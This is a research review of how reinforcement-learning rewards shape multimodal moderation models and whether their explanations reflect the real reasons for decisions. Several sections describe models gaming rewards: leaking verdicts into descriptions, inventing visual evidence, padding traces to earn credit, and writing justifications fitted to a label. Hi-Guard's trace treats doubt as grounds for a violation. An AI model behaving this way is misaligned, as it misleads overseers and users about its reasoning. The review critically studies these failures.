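In *ExPO-HM*, Mei, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a single model to write the explanation and decide whether a meme is hateful. They had found that models trained to explain before answering mostly scored below models trained to answer directly, and that plain GRPO didn't close the gap. The explanations often missed the group under attack or the kind of attack. Mei and colleagues concluded that a right-or-wrong reward is too weak to guide reasoning, and compared it to training human annotators with yes-or-no labels and no manual.

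An expert condensed each dataset's annotation guidelines into a short manual of definitions. For example, "exclusion" means advocating a group's removal, segregation or marginalisation. During supervised fine-tuning, the prompt included the manual, and the model was trained to name the right category. GRPO then used only the detailed categories for the first half of training and added the hateful-or-benign question in the second half. The prompts for GRPO and testing listed the categories without their definitions, so any knowledge of the manual had to be in the model's weights, and changing a definition would require new training.

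Mei and colleagues also added a reward for how firmly the explanation settles the decision. After the model writes an explanation e for a meme x, it assigns a probability to each possible decision d. The entropy of those probabilities measures its remaining uncertainty:

H = −Σ p(d | e, x) log₂ p(d | e, x)

With two possible answers, the entropy H is 1 bit when each has a probability of 50 per cent, and about 0.08 bits when one has 99 per cent and the other 1 per cent. The reward depends on H and on whether the decision is correct.

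| Decision | H at most 0.1 (at least 98.7% sure) | H between 0.1 and 0.5 | H at least 0.5 (at most 89% sure) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.20 | Falls steadily from 0.20 to 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | −0.05 | Rises steadily from 0 to 0.20 | +0.20 |

This reward is added to 1 point for correct format and up to 1 point for accuracy, so a correct decision always scores higher than a wrong one in the same format.

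The reward for doubt helps when every attempt in a group reaches the same decision, such as when four attempts all wrongly flag the health poster. If three were confident and one was hesitant, the confident attempts would earn 0.95 each and the hesitant one 1.20, giving advantages of −0.58 and +1.73. Training would then favour the explanation that left the model less confident in the wrong decision, making the correct decision more likely to appear in a later group.

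The results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, in F1, cover three public datasets. MAMI contains misogynous memes and PrideMM contains memes on LGBTQ+ themes.

| Training | HatefulMemes | Attack type | Target group | MAMI | PrideMM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, direct answer | 75.0 | 64.7 | 71.1 | 78.1 | 75.6 |
| SFT, explanation first | 74.5 | 58.4 | 69.4 | 72.8 | 68.3 |
| Plain GRPO | 74.5 | 61.2 | 64.5 | 76.8 | 73.2 |
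| *ExPO-HM* | 81.1 | 75.6 | 77.2 | 82.3 | 78.7 |

The attack-type and target-group columns also come from HatefulMemes. The 3-billion-parameter version improved more on the hateful-or-benign question, from 63.4 with plain GRPO to 74.7.

Most of the improvement in identifying the attack type came from the manual. Adding it raised F1 on this task from 61.2 to 70.8. Initial training on detailed categories raised the score further to 74.3, and the entropy reward raised it to 75.6. The entropy reward helped more with classifying memes as hateful or benign, where it added 2.7 points. With 1,000 test memes, a score near 80 has a margin of error of roughly 2.5 points, so the 2.7-point gain is plausible but uncertain.

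Mei and colleagues present entropy as a proxy for the quality of an explanation. They found a correlation of −0.78 between a model's average entropy and the score that a judge model gave its explanations. But each of the 60 data points was a training run, so the correlation may only mean that better models are both more certain and better at explaining. The judge scored only explanations of hateful memes, and it also received the model's decision. A model that recognised more of these memes as hateful would probably have scored higher even if its explanations were no better.

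Human ratings give better evidence. Three people rated each explanation's helpfulness from 0 to 4, and the average rose from 1.6 with plain GRPO to 2.2. A rating of 2 means the explanation is partially helpful and usable only with major edits.

The entropy measure has another weakness. The model still has the meme as input when it decides, so its confidence may come from the picture rather than the explanation. In one published example, a photograph of dogs carries the caption "a group of men". *ExPO-HM* correctly labels it hateful, but part of its explanation is that using a dog to represent men is "speciesism", a prejudice against animals that no category in the manual covers.

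The trained model also stayed confident when it was wrong. Its average entropy on wrong decisions was 0.048, well inside the range that the reward treats as overconfident, though higher than the 0.019 on correct ones. Its probabilities became more reliable overall. The Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, fell from 0.287 with plain GRPO to 0.214.

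### A description that gives away the answer

A describer that must lead a decider to the right answer has an easier option than describing the evidence well. It can work out the answer itself and pass it on. Suppose an advertisement promises free running shoes, and its landing page is a sign-up form for a paid survey panel. The correct label is "misleading". The describer might write any of these about the page:

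| Kind of description | Text about the landing page | Reward if the decider answers "misleading" |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | The page invites visitors to join a survey panel. It offers no shoes. | 1 |
| Verdict slipped in | The page doesn't deliver what the advertisement promises. | 1 |
| Invented detail | The page asks for a card number to release the shoes. | 1 |
| Private signal | The page has a busy layout. | 1 |

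The last one works only if the decider has learned to associate busy layouts with misleading pages. That could happen because each round trains the decider on the describer's latest summaries.

Giving away the answer increases the describer's average reward whenever its own guess is more accurate than the decider's reading of an honest description. If the decider is right on 80 per cent of honest descriptions and the describer could guess right 85 per cent of the time, a decider that follows the hint raises the average reward from 0.80 to 0.85. The describer has the pictures and both pages, so its guess may well be more accurate.

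Captioning rewards are harder to cheat in this way. In Xing and colleagues' method, the captioning model writes without seeing the questions that will follow, and the program shuffles the answer options. In moderation, the question is always the same and usually has two possible answers, so a single word in the explanation can give away the answer.

If the describer slips a verdict into its description, decisions may be no less accurate, but the describer is then making them without receiving the policy text. If the platform later edited the policy, the decider might keep following the describer's hint. Reviewers would also find a conclusion where they expected evidence. An invented detail is worse because it looks like evidence, and a reviewer has to open the advertisement to discover that it's false.

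Wrong labels can increase the reward for inventing details. If the larger model mislabels a legitimate advertisement as misleading, accurate descriptions will tend to earn 0. A description that invents a card form could earn 1, and if the other 15 descriptions in a group of 16 earned 0, its advantage would be +3.87.

*ExPO-HM* has a similar loophole. If an explanation ends "so this meme is hateful", the decision that follows has almost no entropy, whether or not the reasons given are good.

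### Does the drift penalty keep descriptions honest?

Ahmed and colleagues anticipated invented details. An appendix defines a fuller reward:

R = α × (1 if the decision is correct, otherwise 0) + β × faithfulness + γ × fluency

Faithfulness measures whether the summary accurately reflects the advertisement and its landing page. In the experiments, they set β and γ to zero because they found the accuracy reward and the KL penalty "sufficient to maintain both faithfulness and fluency". None of their published measurements tests this claim. They report the precision, recall and F1 of the decisions, but they report no comparison of the summaries with the advertisements. They also don't give the weight of the KL penalty.

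Such a penalty may not be enough, because a verdict or an invented card form takes only a few words. At the weight *DeepSeekMath* used, even raising one token's probability from 1 to 50 per cent adds only about 0.12 to the penalty at that token. Averaged over two summaries totalling several hundred words, that is negligible beside a reward of 1.

One of Ahmed and colleagues' results gives their claim some indirect support. In the version with no real misleading examples, the artificial violations existed only as text, so the describer could train only on legitimate advertisements. Descriptions therefore earned a reward only when they led the decider to answer "not misleading". The describer could have earned full reward by making every landing page sound like its advertisement, and the system would then have missed real violations. But the system caught 93.64 per cent of misleading advertisements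 in round 3, up from 91.96 per cent before any refinement, so the describer apparently didn't learn to hide mismatches on a large scale. It could still have invented details on a smaller scale, and the decider's continued training on artificial violations may have compensated for some of these inventions.

The evidence from captioning is less reassuring. In *CCCaption*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a reward for answering questions and found that late in training, the captions became markedly less correct while the reward kept rising. They suggest that the model learned to answer the questions but also invented details that no question covered. To fix this, they split each caption into short statements, have a judge model rate each one against the picture, and add the average rating to the reward. This brings back a judge that may not look at pictures carefully, although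 it now checks only one narrow statement at a time.

Explanations that reveal the verdict need a different check. Research on explanations calls this problem label leakage. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) tests whether a model can predict the answer from the explanation alone. It then measures how much the explanation improves predictions, separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, and averages the two results. *RORA* (2024), another scoring method, also aims to keep leakage from distorting its scores.

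These tests don't transfer directly to a decider that receives only the description, since it has no other information about the post. A developer could instead give an outside model the description without the policy and ask for the decision. If the model did nearly as well as it does with the policy, the description might contain the verdict, or it might just contain very clear evidence. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* itself warns that leakage doesn't make an explanation bad. The test would be most informative for rules that a model couldn't guess from common sense, such as Xiaohongshu's definition of a minor.

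ByteDance's moderation system shows how a platform might measure invented details in captions. In *UNIVID*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write captions of up to 150 words that highlight possible violations. They used supervised fine-tuning on captions that GPT-4o drafted and annotators corrected, partly against the company's policy. To evaluate the model's captions, Gemini 2.5 Pro split each one into separate events and checked them against a reference caption that people had refined.

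On harmless videos, the reference supported 82.3 per cent of the events in captions from *UNIVID*'s 7-billion-parameter model. Gemini's captions scored 95.2 per cent, though Gemini was also the judge. On violating videos, the two models' captions included about the same share of the events that showed the violation, 54.3 and 55.1 per cent. Yang and colleagues don't report how many events were unsupported in captions of violating videos. A similar check on Ahmed and colleagues' summaries, before and after each refinement, would show directly whether the drift penalty was sufficient.

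### One description for many policies

*UNIVID* also describes videos in text before making a moderation decision, but relies less on that text. Its captions help a filter pick out risky videos and another component find similar past violations. The main decision model uses the video frames, along with the title, speech and other text. Yang and colleagues list as a limitation that they don't use GRPO or rewards based on the policy.

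Training without such a reward may have an advantage, because a general caption can serve many purposes. ByteDance replaced more than 1,000 policy-specific models with one captioning model, and reuses the captions to detect new trends and match advertisements with videos. In a simulation, the new system cut the share of views going to missed violations from 0.255 to 0.146 per cent.

Ahmed and colleagues argue that their design should be similarly flexible, because when a policy changes, the platform can retrain the decider on text and leave the describer alone. They tested the design only on misleading advertisements and reported no experiment in which the policy changed. The version without real misleading examples simulates the launch of a new policy, but they used the same policy and trained the describer for it.

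A describer trained for one policy may work poorly for the next. The reward on this task doesn't encourage it to mention a beer bottle at the edge of a picture unless the bottle helps to show whether the landing page matches. If the platform later used the decider to enforce a rule on alcohol, the summary might omit the bottle, and retraining the decider on text could not recover it. The platform would have to retrain the describer too, or keep an untrained one for policies it hasn't written yet.

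## Whether the explanation is the reason for the decision

When one model describes a post and another decides from the description alone, the decision has to depend on the text. Most moderation models write the reasoning trace and make the decision themselves, with access to the picture throughout, so the trace may contain the reasons for the decision or only reasons that happen to fit it. Developers often call such output "policy-aligned reasoning", but that phrase covers several claims, and each needs its own evidence.

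### Four separate claims

A trace might name the right clause, state it correctly, apply it to what the post shows, and contain the reasons the decision depends on. The invented traces below pass or fail each of these four tests, using the underage-drinking clause and its made-up exception for public-health campaigns.

| Claim | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Names the right clause (bar post) | "This falls under Underage Drinking." | "This falls under Underage Smoking." |
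| States the clause correctly (bar post) | "The clause covers minors who drink, hold a beer bottle or are in an alcohol-related setting." | "The clause covers only minors who are visibly drunk." |
| Applies the clause to the post (health poster) | "The boy looks fifteen and holds a beer, but the ministry's warning about liver damage makes this a campaign against underage drinking. The exception applies." | "The boy looks fifteen and holds a beer, and the line of text advertises the brand. The exception does not apply." |
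| The decision depends on these reasons (health poster) | "The ministry's warning makes this a campaign, so the exception applies." The moderator switches to "violation" when a tester replaces the warning with a brewery's slogan. | The same words, but the moderator answers "No Risk" with either text on the poster. |

A trace can pass any one of these tests and fail another. For example, a moderation model might misquote the policy clause and then follow the misquotation. Its decision would then depend on the trace and be wrong because of it.

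The claims also need different checks. A short program can compare the named clause with the label, and quoted wording with the policy. A person or a judge model has to look at the post to check how the policy was applied to it. Reading the traces can't settle the last claim, because the passing and failing traces are identical. The failing moderator may have learned that posters are always allowed. Only an experiment would reveal this, such as altering the post, the trace or the policy and checking whether the decision changes.

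Developers can also easily overstate how much a decision depends on the trace before it. A trace usually ends with a verdict, which the decision nearly always repeats. If a developer reversed that verdict, the decision would probably change too, but this wouldn't show that the verdict came from the sentences before it. The model may have reached the verdict from the picture and then written reasons to match.

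### What a platform owes the person who posted

The difference matters legally in the European Union. Under Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, a platform that removes or restricts a post must give the user a statement of reasons. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the statement as a tool to help users understand and potentially challenge the decision. Article 17, as reprinted in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires the statement to include "the facts and circumstances relied on in taking the decision" and, where applicable, information on the use of automated means.

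Read literally, "relied on" concerns the fourth claim. If a platform copies a moderation model's trace into the statement, and the trace contains reasons that didn't affect the decision, the user receives the wrong facts even when the removal was justified.

Suppose the platform removes the health poster and tells the ministry that the boy's beer bottle was the reason. The ministry redraws the poster without the bottle but keeps the boy and the warning. If the model's decision actually depends on a young face next to the word "alcohol", it will remove the new poster too, and the ministry won't know what to change or contest. A human moderator who reviews the post and adopts the stated reasons would avoid this problem, but platforms use these models partly to reduce such review.

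### What Meta measured

Liu and colleagues point out that moderation has no equivalent of a compiler. This applies mainly to the last two claims, since a program could check clause names and quotations. The terms they use for their own measurements need careful reading.

Liu and colleagues use "faithfulness" to mean how well the model follows its instructions, and "factuality" to mean how well it keeps to the facts in the policy. They didn't measure whether the model's stated reasons are the real reasons for its decisions, which is what other researchers often mean by "faithfulness".

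Applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model severely weakened its ability to follow instructions, and it wrote unstructured or off-topic text. Supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning kept the form of the reasoning stable, but the model invented more. It supported the correct label with plausible, well-organised justifications that were sometimes wrong or had no basis in the policy.

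A label-match reward could easily produce this result. Suppose a fine-tuned moderator always restates the clause before deciding on the bar post. In one trace, it restates the clause correctly but classifies the girls as adults and reaches the wrong decision. In another, it misstates the clause as a ban on anyone under 25 appearing in a bar, but reaches the right decision. Training then reinforces the whole second answer, including the false version of the clause.

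The apparent fall in factual errors during training isn't evidence against this, because the traces also became shorter. If 5 per cent of statements are false regardless of length, and errors occur independently, the chance of at least one error is 64 per cent in a trace with 20 statements and 19 per cent in a trace with four. Measuring the error rate per statement would remove this effect, though a short trace might still contain only the easy statements.

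Liu and colleagues published these comparisons as curves, without giving the numbers in the text. Their measurements don't establish their conclusion that the model increasingly fits its justifications to the label. A judge can find that a trace misstates the policy, but to find out whether the model made its decision before writing the trace, one would have to test whether the decision depends on the trace.

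Another of their methods makes some of the reasons easier to check. After writing its trace, the model gives a first decision, answers short questions about the evidence, such as whether the post contains a web address, and then decides again. On their third task, the method raised the share of violations caught at 90 per cent precision from 0.05 to 0.59. Code could verify the answer about the web address. But the model gives its first decision before answering the questions, so it might fit its answers to that decision. Liu and colleagues don't report how often the model changed its decision after answering the questions.

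### Two traces from Hi-Guard

Li and colleagues present two of Hi-Guard's traces as examples of reasoning that follows the policy. Both traces end in the correct category path without justifying it.

Drinking in a bar breaks this clause only if the drinker is a minor, but Hi-Guard's trace for the bar post mentions the drinking and not the girls' age or the caption. The model may have used the caption without mentioning it, or it may have learned that pictures of young women in bars usually have this label, and the trace is consistent with both.

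The other post shows studio portraits of children, with a caption about a child growing up. The correct category is Underwear Exposure, which the policy defines as minors wearing only underwear or accidentally exposing it. Hi-Guard's trace describes a bottle of alcohol beside one girl, then tank tops and shorts that some viewers might find revealing. According to the trace, such clothes aren't a problem by default, and the key consideration is whether they suit the child's age. The trace ends with the statement that "it is unclear whether any actual risk factors are present", followed by a recommendation of caution and the name of the violation.

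This trace cites the right clause but replaces its definition with a test of age-appropriate clothing, and it does not mention any underwear in the picture. Its answer follows only from the idea that doubtful cases should count as violations. That rule does not appear in the clauses Li and colleagues quote, and a moderator that applied it consistently would flag many family photographs. The label is also puzzling, because Li and colleagues describe the child as wearing light summer clothing.

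Li and colleagues, however, praise Hi-Guard's trace for acknowledging the ambiguity and explaining the need for prudence. They criticise the trace from a plainer version of the model, trained with a label-match reward, because it reports nothing sexual or violent and then answers "Underwear exposure" without connecting the two. The same criticism applies to Hi-Guard's trace. Both models gave the recorded label after text that leaned towards "No Risk", which suggests that something other than the written reasons determined the answer. Two examples can't show how common this is, although researchers usually publish favourable ones.

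### What human moderators preferred

The human ratings are more favourable to Hi-Guard. The five professional moderators rated its trace the best of three in 73.3 per cent of cases. They preferred the plain label-match model's trace in 15.4 per cent, and the trace from a version of Hi-Guard without the graded reward in 11.3 per cent.

The last figure is surprising because that version had the same policy definitions in its prompt as Hi-Guard, yet the moderators chose its traces less often than those of a model with no definitions. The definitions alone therefore don't explain the preference for Hi-Guard. The graded reward scores only the category path and the format, so how it could have improved the reasoning so much is unclear. Li and colleagues compared one trained model of each kind, and repeated training runs might have produced a different ranking.

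A ranking also can't show that the top-ranked trace is good. For the portraits, the plain model's trace mostly describes children sitting with dolls, so Hi-Guard's trace could easily be ranked higher without justifying its answer.

A greater limitation is that Li and colleagues included only correctly classified posts and supplied the correct label with the traces. In daily work, human moderators don't know the correct label, and they most need an informative trace when the model is wrong. About half of the posts that Hi-Guard put in a risk category during its live test didn't belong there, and nobody rated the traces for such mistakes. A persuasive trace could make those mistakes harder to catch. A more useful study would give moderators a mixture of right and wrong decisions without the correct labels, and measure whether they catch more errors with the trace than without it.

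### Right answers with invented evidence

A moderation model can state a policy clause correctly and still misapply it by describing something that isn't in the picture. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines how training can encourage this. In one example, a model answers a question about a chart correctly and earns a high reward, even though it invented the visual evidence it gives.

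For their main experiments, they trained Qwen3-VL models to answer harmless questions about pictures and refuse risky ones, using three rewards:

- The structure reward scored only the form of the output and strongly favoured refusal.
- The answer reward also looked for keywords from a reference answer.
- The evidence reward added a keyword check for visual details and a penalty for invented ones.

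A much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, then judged whether each answer was a case of reward hacking, such as refusing a harmless question, inventing evidence or repeating a template.

| Reward | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| Answer | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| Evidence, checked by keywords | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

The figures are reward-hacking rates on clear-cut inputs. Adding the evidence check raised the rate at every model size. Yao and colleagues explain that a model can satisfy a keyword check by mentioning objects without grounding them in the picture. A moderation model rewarded for words such as "bottle" and "teenager" could do the same. Under the evidence reward, the 2B model's rate rose from 27.7 per cent on clear-cut inputs to 36.7 per cent on ambiguous ones, a larger increase than under the other two rewards.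 This is worrying for moderation because borderline posts most need accurate evidence.

For questions about charts, Yao and colleagues checked the evidence with a vision-language judge instead of keywords, and the rate fell from 10.0 to 8.5 per cent. They conclude that evidence rewards help only when the verifier is reliable, which is plausible, but the comparison changes the task as well as the verifier. The same judge was used to train the model and to measure the result, so part of the small improvement may come from the model learning what that judge accepts.

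We also can't tell how often a moderator would invent a bottle, because the rates combine invented evidence with needless refusals. The structure reward isn't a label-match reward, so its 42.6 per cent is weak evidence about the moderators trained to match labels.

### Reasoning that weakens perception

Long reasoning can also lead a model to misread a picture. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* tested three open vision-language models by stopping their reasoning at points such as commas and line breaks and asking for an immediate answer. Early reasoning improved accuracy considerably, but later reasoning added little or reduced it. On two benchmarks with detailed or deceptive pictures, accuracy ended more than two points below its peak.

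GPT-5 classified one model's errors, attributing 55.23 per cent to misreading the picture, 33.05 per cent to faulty logic and the rest to gaps in knowledge. In many of the misreadings, the model had answered correctly at an earlier stopping point. This somewhat overstates the harm done by further reasoning, because a model that has to answer at many points has many chances to guess correctly.

The suggested cause is "visual forgetting", in which the model attends less to the image as its own text accumulates. Showing the image again four times during the reasoning raised average accuracy by around 1.5 points over ordinary reasoning, which supports that explanation.

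*More Thought, Less Accuracy?* also bases a reward on this idea. The training program inserts true and false statements about the picture at points along the trace, and the model judges each one. For the health poster, a false statement might be that the boy is holding a glass of milk. The model's score is added to the accuracy and format rewards as a perception reward. The resulting 7B model scored 2 to 4 per cent higher on average than strong alternatives. Correct judgments show that the model can still read the picture at that point, although it might not use what it reads in its argument.

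The benchmarks covered mathematics, logic and general visual questions, and a moderation model's trace is often much shorter than a worked mathematics problem. Still, a length reward that keeps traces from shrinking might reduce visual accuracy somewhat, and a platform should measure that effect before adding one.

Stopping a moderation model's reasoning early would also help test whether its decisions depend on that reasoning. If the model gave the same decision before its first sentence of reasoning as after its last on nearly every post, the reasoning would have little effect on its decisions. Unchanged decisions on easy posts would be weaker evidence, because careful reasoning may simply confirm a correct initial decision. The test would be most informative on posts that involve exceptions to the policy.

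### Rewards for locating the offending moment

A developer can require the model to locate the evidence, instead of having a judge check whether the trace describes it correctly. *Complementing Text Based Moderation with Multimodal Grounding* does this for short videos about internet finance that push viewers towards fraud, for instance by flashing a QR code for a private chat group. Annotators marked the time and category of 3,194 such events in the dataset's 2,419 videos. The model writes a trace of up to 50 words, then the start and end times of each event, then its category.

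A simple score for location is intersection over union (IoU), which divides the time the predicted and true intervals share by the total time they cover. If a teenager drinks from second 40 to second 48 and the model answers 44 to 52, the intervals share 4 seconds out of 12, so the score is 0.33. An answer covering all of a 106-second video would score only 0.08. Answers of 50 to 58 and 90 to 98 both score 0, so if every answer in a group misses completely, GRPO gets no signal about which was closer.

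The final version of the reward uses a smoother measure of overlap that penalises missed events more than spurious ones. It multiplies this by a category score, (0.4 + 0.6 × category accuracy), and gives more weight to rare categories. Because the scores are multiplied, a model that names the right category but points to a distant moment as evidence earns almost nothing for location and category combined, whereas a label-match reward would give it full reward. In the study, location stopped improving when the scores were added instead.

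Multiplication caused a different problem in an early version: the model learned to locate events but nearly always chose the most common category, such as requests for likes and follows, and found only 7 per cent of the private-chat events. Resampling the training videos and matching each predicted event to a true one raised this to 100 per cent. The later version that favours catching every event found 46 per cent. The test set has only 35 private-chat events, so these figures are imprecise.

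| System | Recall, averaged over categories | Recall on events without on-screen text | Average IoU × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing text-based system | 69.2% | About 0 | 14.49 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 55.0% | 41.7% | 26.52 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 67.0% | 60.1% | 14.97 |
| Untrained 32B model | 36.7% | – | 4.72 |

The abstract reports the location score of 26.52 and the recall of 67.0 per cent, but they come from two different trained models. The model with 67.0 per cent recall is hardly better at locating events than the text-based system.

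The comparison for events without text also needs caution. Such events make up at least 37 per cent of every category, so a system that missed them all could reach at most 63 per cent average recall. The text-based system's 69.2 per cent is higher, so the two recall columns must be calculated differently.

A model can exploit even this kind of reward. In one experiment, the model earned extra reward for placing the centre of an interval near the true centre and predicting the right number of events. The training reward rose to about 1.0, but average IoU was only 2.19, compared with 13.48 for a reward based on IoU alone. Training videos contain 1.30 events on average, so a model that always predicted one event would often get the count right without watching the video. The model also repeated time ranges in its trace to earn more reward for mentioning them, until the study capped that reward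 at one mention.

A correct interval is good evidence that the model found the right moment, and it lets a human moderator check a few seconds of video instead of all of it. But the trace and the interval are separate parts of the answer, so the written reasons can be wrong even when the interval is right. Exceptions are even harder to check this way. A moderator could point to the ministry's warning on the health poster to show that the exception applies, but no particular part of a party photograph shows that it isn't from a public-health campaign.

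### Separate credit for seeing and inferring

GRPO normally gives every token in a response the same advantage, so when the final answer is correct, training reinforces invented details as strongly as accurate ones. *Structured Role-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the response into a description of the picture and reasoning from that description, and gives the two parts different credit.

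The researchers first tested whether untrained Qwen models used their evidence. When they replaced the picture with an unrelated one, 22 to 28 per cent of originally correct answers stayed correct, some perhaps by luck. They then kept the model's answers fixed and measured how likely each token was under altered inputs. Hiding the picture reduced the typical probability of a token by 18 to 25 per cent in the description, but by only 1 to 4 per cent in the argument. Removing the description reduced it by 13 to 24 per cent in the argument, so the argument depended partly on the description. These are averages over all the tokens, so they don't show how often the final answer would change.

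Training uses the same comparisons. After GRPO has calculated the advantage of an answer:

1. The program masks parts of the picture and recalculates the probability of each token in the description.
2. It removes the description and recalculates the probability of each token in the argument.
3. In an answer with a positive advantage, a token's score is its original probability divided by the new one. In an answer with a negative advantage, the program inverts this ratio.
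4. Tokens with above-average scores get a larger share of the advantage and those with below-average scores a smaller share, within fixed limits.

If the model gives "beer" a probability of 0.6 with the full picture and 0.2 with the masked one, the word scores 3 in a correct answer. A word such as "the", which is equally likely in both cases, scores 1. The reward still depends only on whether the answer and format are correct, so the method needs no judge or annotated evidence.

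The 7B model averaged 54.96 over nine benchmarks, compared with 50.81 for ordinary GRPO. The method also penalizes tokens the model is uncertain about, and without this penalty the average fell to 50.70. Splitting the credit was therefore not enough by itself, although removing either kind of credit while keeping the penalty also lowered the score by several points. Two judge models rated the descriptions as containing more of the relevant facts and fewer errors. Jiang and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove that better perception caused the higher scores.

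A trace can depend on the picture without being relevant to the policy. A trace that flags the bar post for its seedy lighting may depend on the picture as much as one that mentions the beer, so this method could give extra credit to the sentence about the lighting. It would tend to give less credit to the line in which the girls say they told the staff they were 20, because that line comes from the caption, which remains available when the program masks the picture.

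## Whether decisions change when the policy's text changes

A tester can check whether a moderation model uses its policy by keeping the image fixed and changing the rule so that the correct decision changes. If the model's decision stays the same, the model isn't applying the new text. This test doesn't require interpreting a reasoning trace.

Moderation is policy-conditioned when the model receives the policy's text as input and the right answer can change with that text. If a platform deletes the invented exception for public-health campaigns, the health ministry's poster becomes a violation, even though the poster hasn't changed. Most of the moderators described so far had the policy in their prompts, but their developers tested them under only one version of it. Even Li and colleagues' test of Hi-Guard on unseen categories changed the posts along with the rules.

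### The best possible score without reading the policy

Suppose a test judges each image under two policies. A model that ignores the text gives the same answer both times. If the correct decision is the same under both policies, the model can get both cases right. If the correct decisions are opposite, it gets exactly one right, whichever answer it gives. When a share f of the pairs have opposite labels, its best possible accuracy is

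(1 − f) × 1 + f × ½ = 1 − f/2

For example, a tester might have a model judge the bar post and the health poster, each with and without the exception. The bar post is a violation both times, while the poster's label changes. Because the label changes in half the pairs, a model that ignores the policy can get at most 75 per cent right, which it does by always answering "violation". If the label changed in only 2 per cent of pairs, such a model could get 99 per cent right, so high accuracy would be almost no evidence that a model uses the policy.

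A score clearly above the ceiling shows that the text influenced the decisions. A lower score is harder to interpret, because a model can read the policy correctly and still misjudge the picture.

A stricter method gives credit for a reversed pair only when both decisions are right. A model that always repeats its answer then scores 0, and one that guesses each decision at random with equal odds scores 25 per cent on average. A score well below 25 per cent therefore suggests that the model usually gives the same answer for an image even when the policy is reversed.

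### Reversals in the training data

The same arithmetic applies to rewards. With a label-match reward, a moderator that ignores the policy can earn up to 1 − f/2 per decision, where f is now the share of reversed pairs in the training set. The reward can therefore make the moderator read the policy only if the training data contain reversed pairs, and if there are only a few, ignoring the policy lowers the reward very little.

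Even many reversals may not be enough with GRPO, because it never compares the moderator's answers under the two versions of the policy. If the moderator flags the health poster in every attempt, with or without the exception, the answers within each group are all the same and the moderator learns nothing from either group.

The reversals also need to be hard to predict from superficial wording. If every permissive policy in the training set begins with "adults only", the model can learn to rely on that phrase and ignore the rest of the policy.

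Some developers deliberately create examples whose correct label reverses when the policy changes. *SingGuard* describes a pipeline that pairs safety data with different versions of the active policy, labels the data according to each version, and checks that the labels match the policy. The built-in policy covers more than 80 types of risk, but users can supply a subset, narrow or widen a rule, or add new rules.

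### SafeGuard-VL

Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, used GRPO to train a moderator for changing policies. They work at Fudan University, Tencent and Peking University, and their model, SafeGuard-VL, starts from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Training has two stages:

1. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to describe unsafe content, without asking it for a decision. The untrained model captions about 100,000 images, often leaving out the harmful details. A second model, Gemma 27B, adds those details, and SafeGuard-VL learns to write the revised captions.
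2. GRPO trains the model on pairs of an image and a policy, with a reward for matching the safe or unsafe label.

Learning to describe a picture before judging it makes sense when the judgment depends on the policy, but the captions may omit details needed to apply an exception. Piao and colleagues say that Gemma must leave neutral details unchanged, but the prompt in the supplement to *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* instructs it to delete scenery, neutral objects and people unrelated to the harm. In a caption of the health poster, the ministry's name could easily count as a neutral detail and be deleted.

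Piao and colleagues tested several versions on UnsafeBench, a public set of safe and unsafe images in nine categories. The general score averages four tests of ordinary visual understanding.

| Version | UnsafeBench | General score |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41.7 | 56.9 |
| SFT without the added details | 53.2 | 54.5 |
| SFT with the added details | 67.0 | 53.4 |
| SFT with the added details, then GRPO | 72.2 | 53.1 |
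| GRPO without SFT | 62.4 | 57.0 |

The captions account for about 25 of the 30 points gained by the complete pipeline. GRPO added the remaining 5, and raised the score by more than 20 when used alone. But this test used one policy, OpenAI's content policy, for every image, so no image's label changed and a model that ignored the policy could in principle score 100. The results show that SafeGuard-VL became better at recognising unsafe images under a conventional policy.

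### SafeEditBench

To test how models respond to different policies, Piao and colleagues built SafeEditBench. They took unsafe images from the test set of the earlier project *LlavaGuard* (2024) and had an image editor make a safe copy of each, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. Human annotators then labelled 62 pairs under five policies, L1 to L5. They labelled 0 per cent of the images unsafe under L1, the most permissive policy, rising to 59 per cent under L5, which bans even pictures of people kissing. Google's Gemini wrote the policies, and Piao and colleagues say the policies' definitions did not appear in training.

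The scores are F1, except for L1, where every image is safe and the score is accuracy.

| Model | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 47.5 | 20.6 | 37.4 | 70.9 | 70.3 | 48.7 |
| SafeGuard-VL, GRPO without SFT | 44.1 | 20.3 | 35.2 | 70.4 | 64.7 | 45.6 |
| SafeGuard-VL, GRPO on edited images | 54.2 | 23.1 | 35.9 | 72.6 | 66.2 | 49.4 |
| QwenGuard-7B | 16.1 | 13.6 | 32.6 | 66.0 | 52.3 | 32.8 |

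The GRPO-only model scored almost 13 points higher than QwenGuard-7B, which was trained on the same data by supervised fine-tuning, but three points lower than the untrained model. Adding edited image pairs to the training data, made in the same way as the test pairs, raised the score to less than a point above the untrained model's. Piao and colleagues report no SafeEditBench result for the complete pipeline or for the captions alone, so their claim of superior generalisation across policies rests on variants that did little or no better than the untrained model.

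Differences this small may be due to chance. The published L1 scores fit a test set of 118 images, of which the untrained model got 56 right, the GRPO-only model 52 and the version with edited images 64. (The simple averages of the five columns also differ slightly from the published overall scores, though the order is the same.)

F1 can also hide a model's failure to distinguish safe images from unsafe ones. Under L5, a model that calls every image unsafe has a recall of 100 per cent and a precision of 59 per cent. Its F1 is about 74, which is higher than the score of any of the four models in the table.

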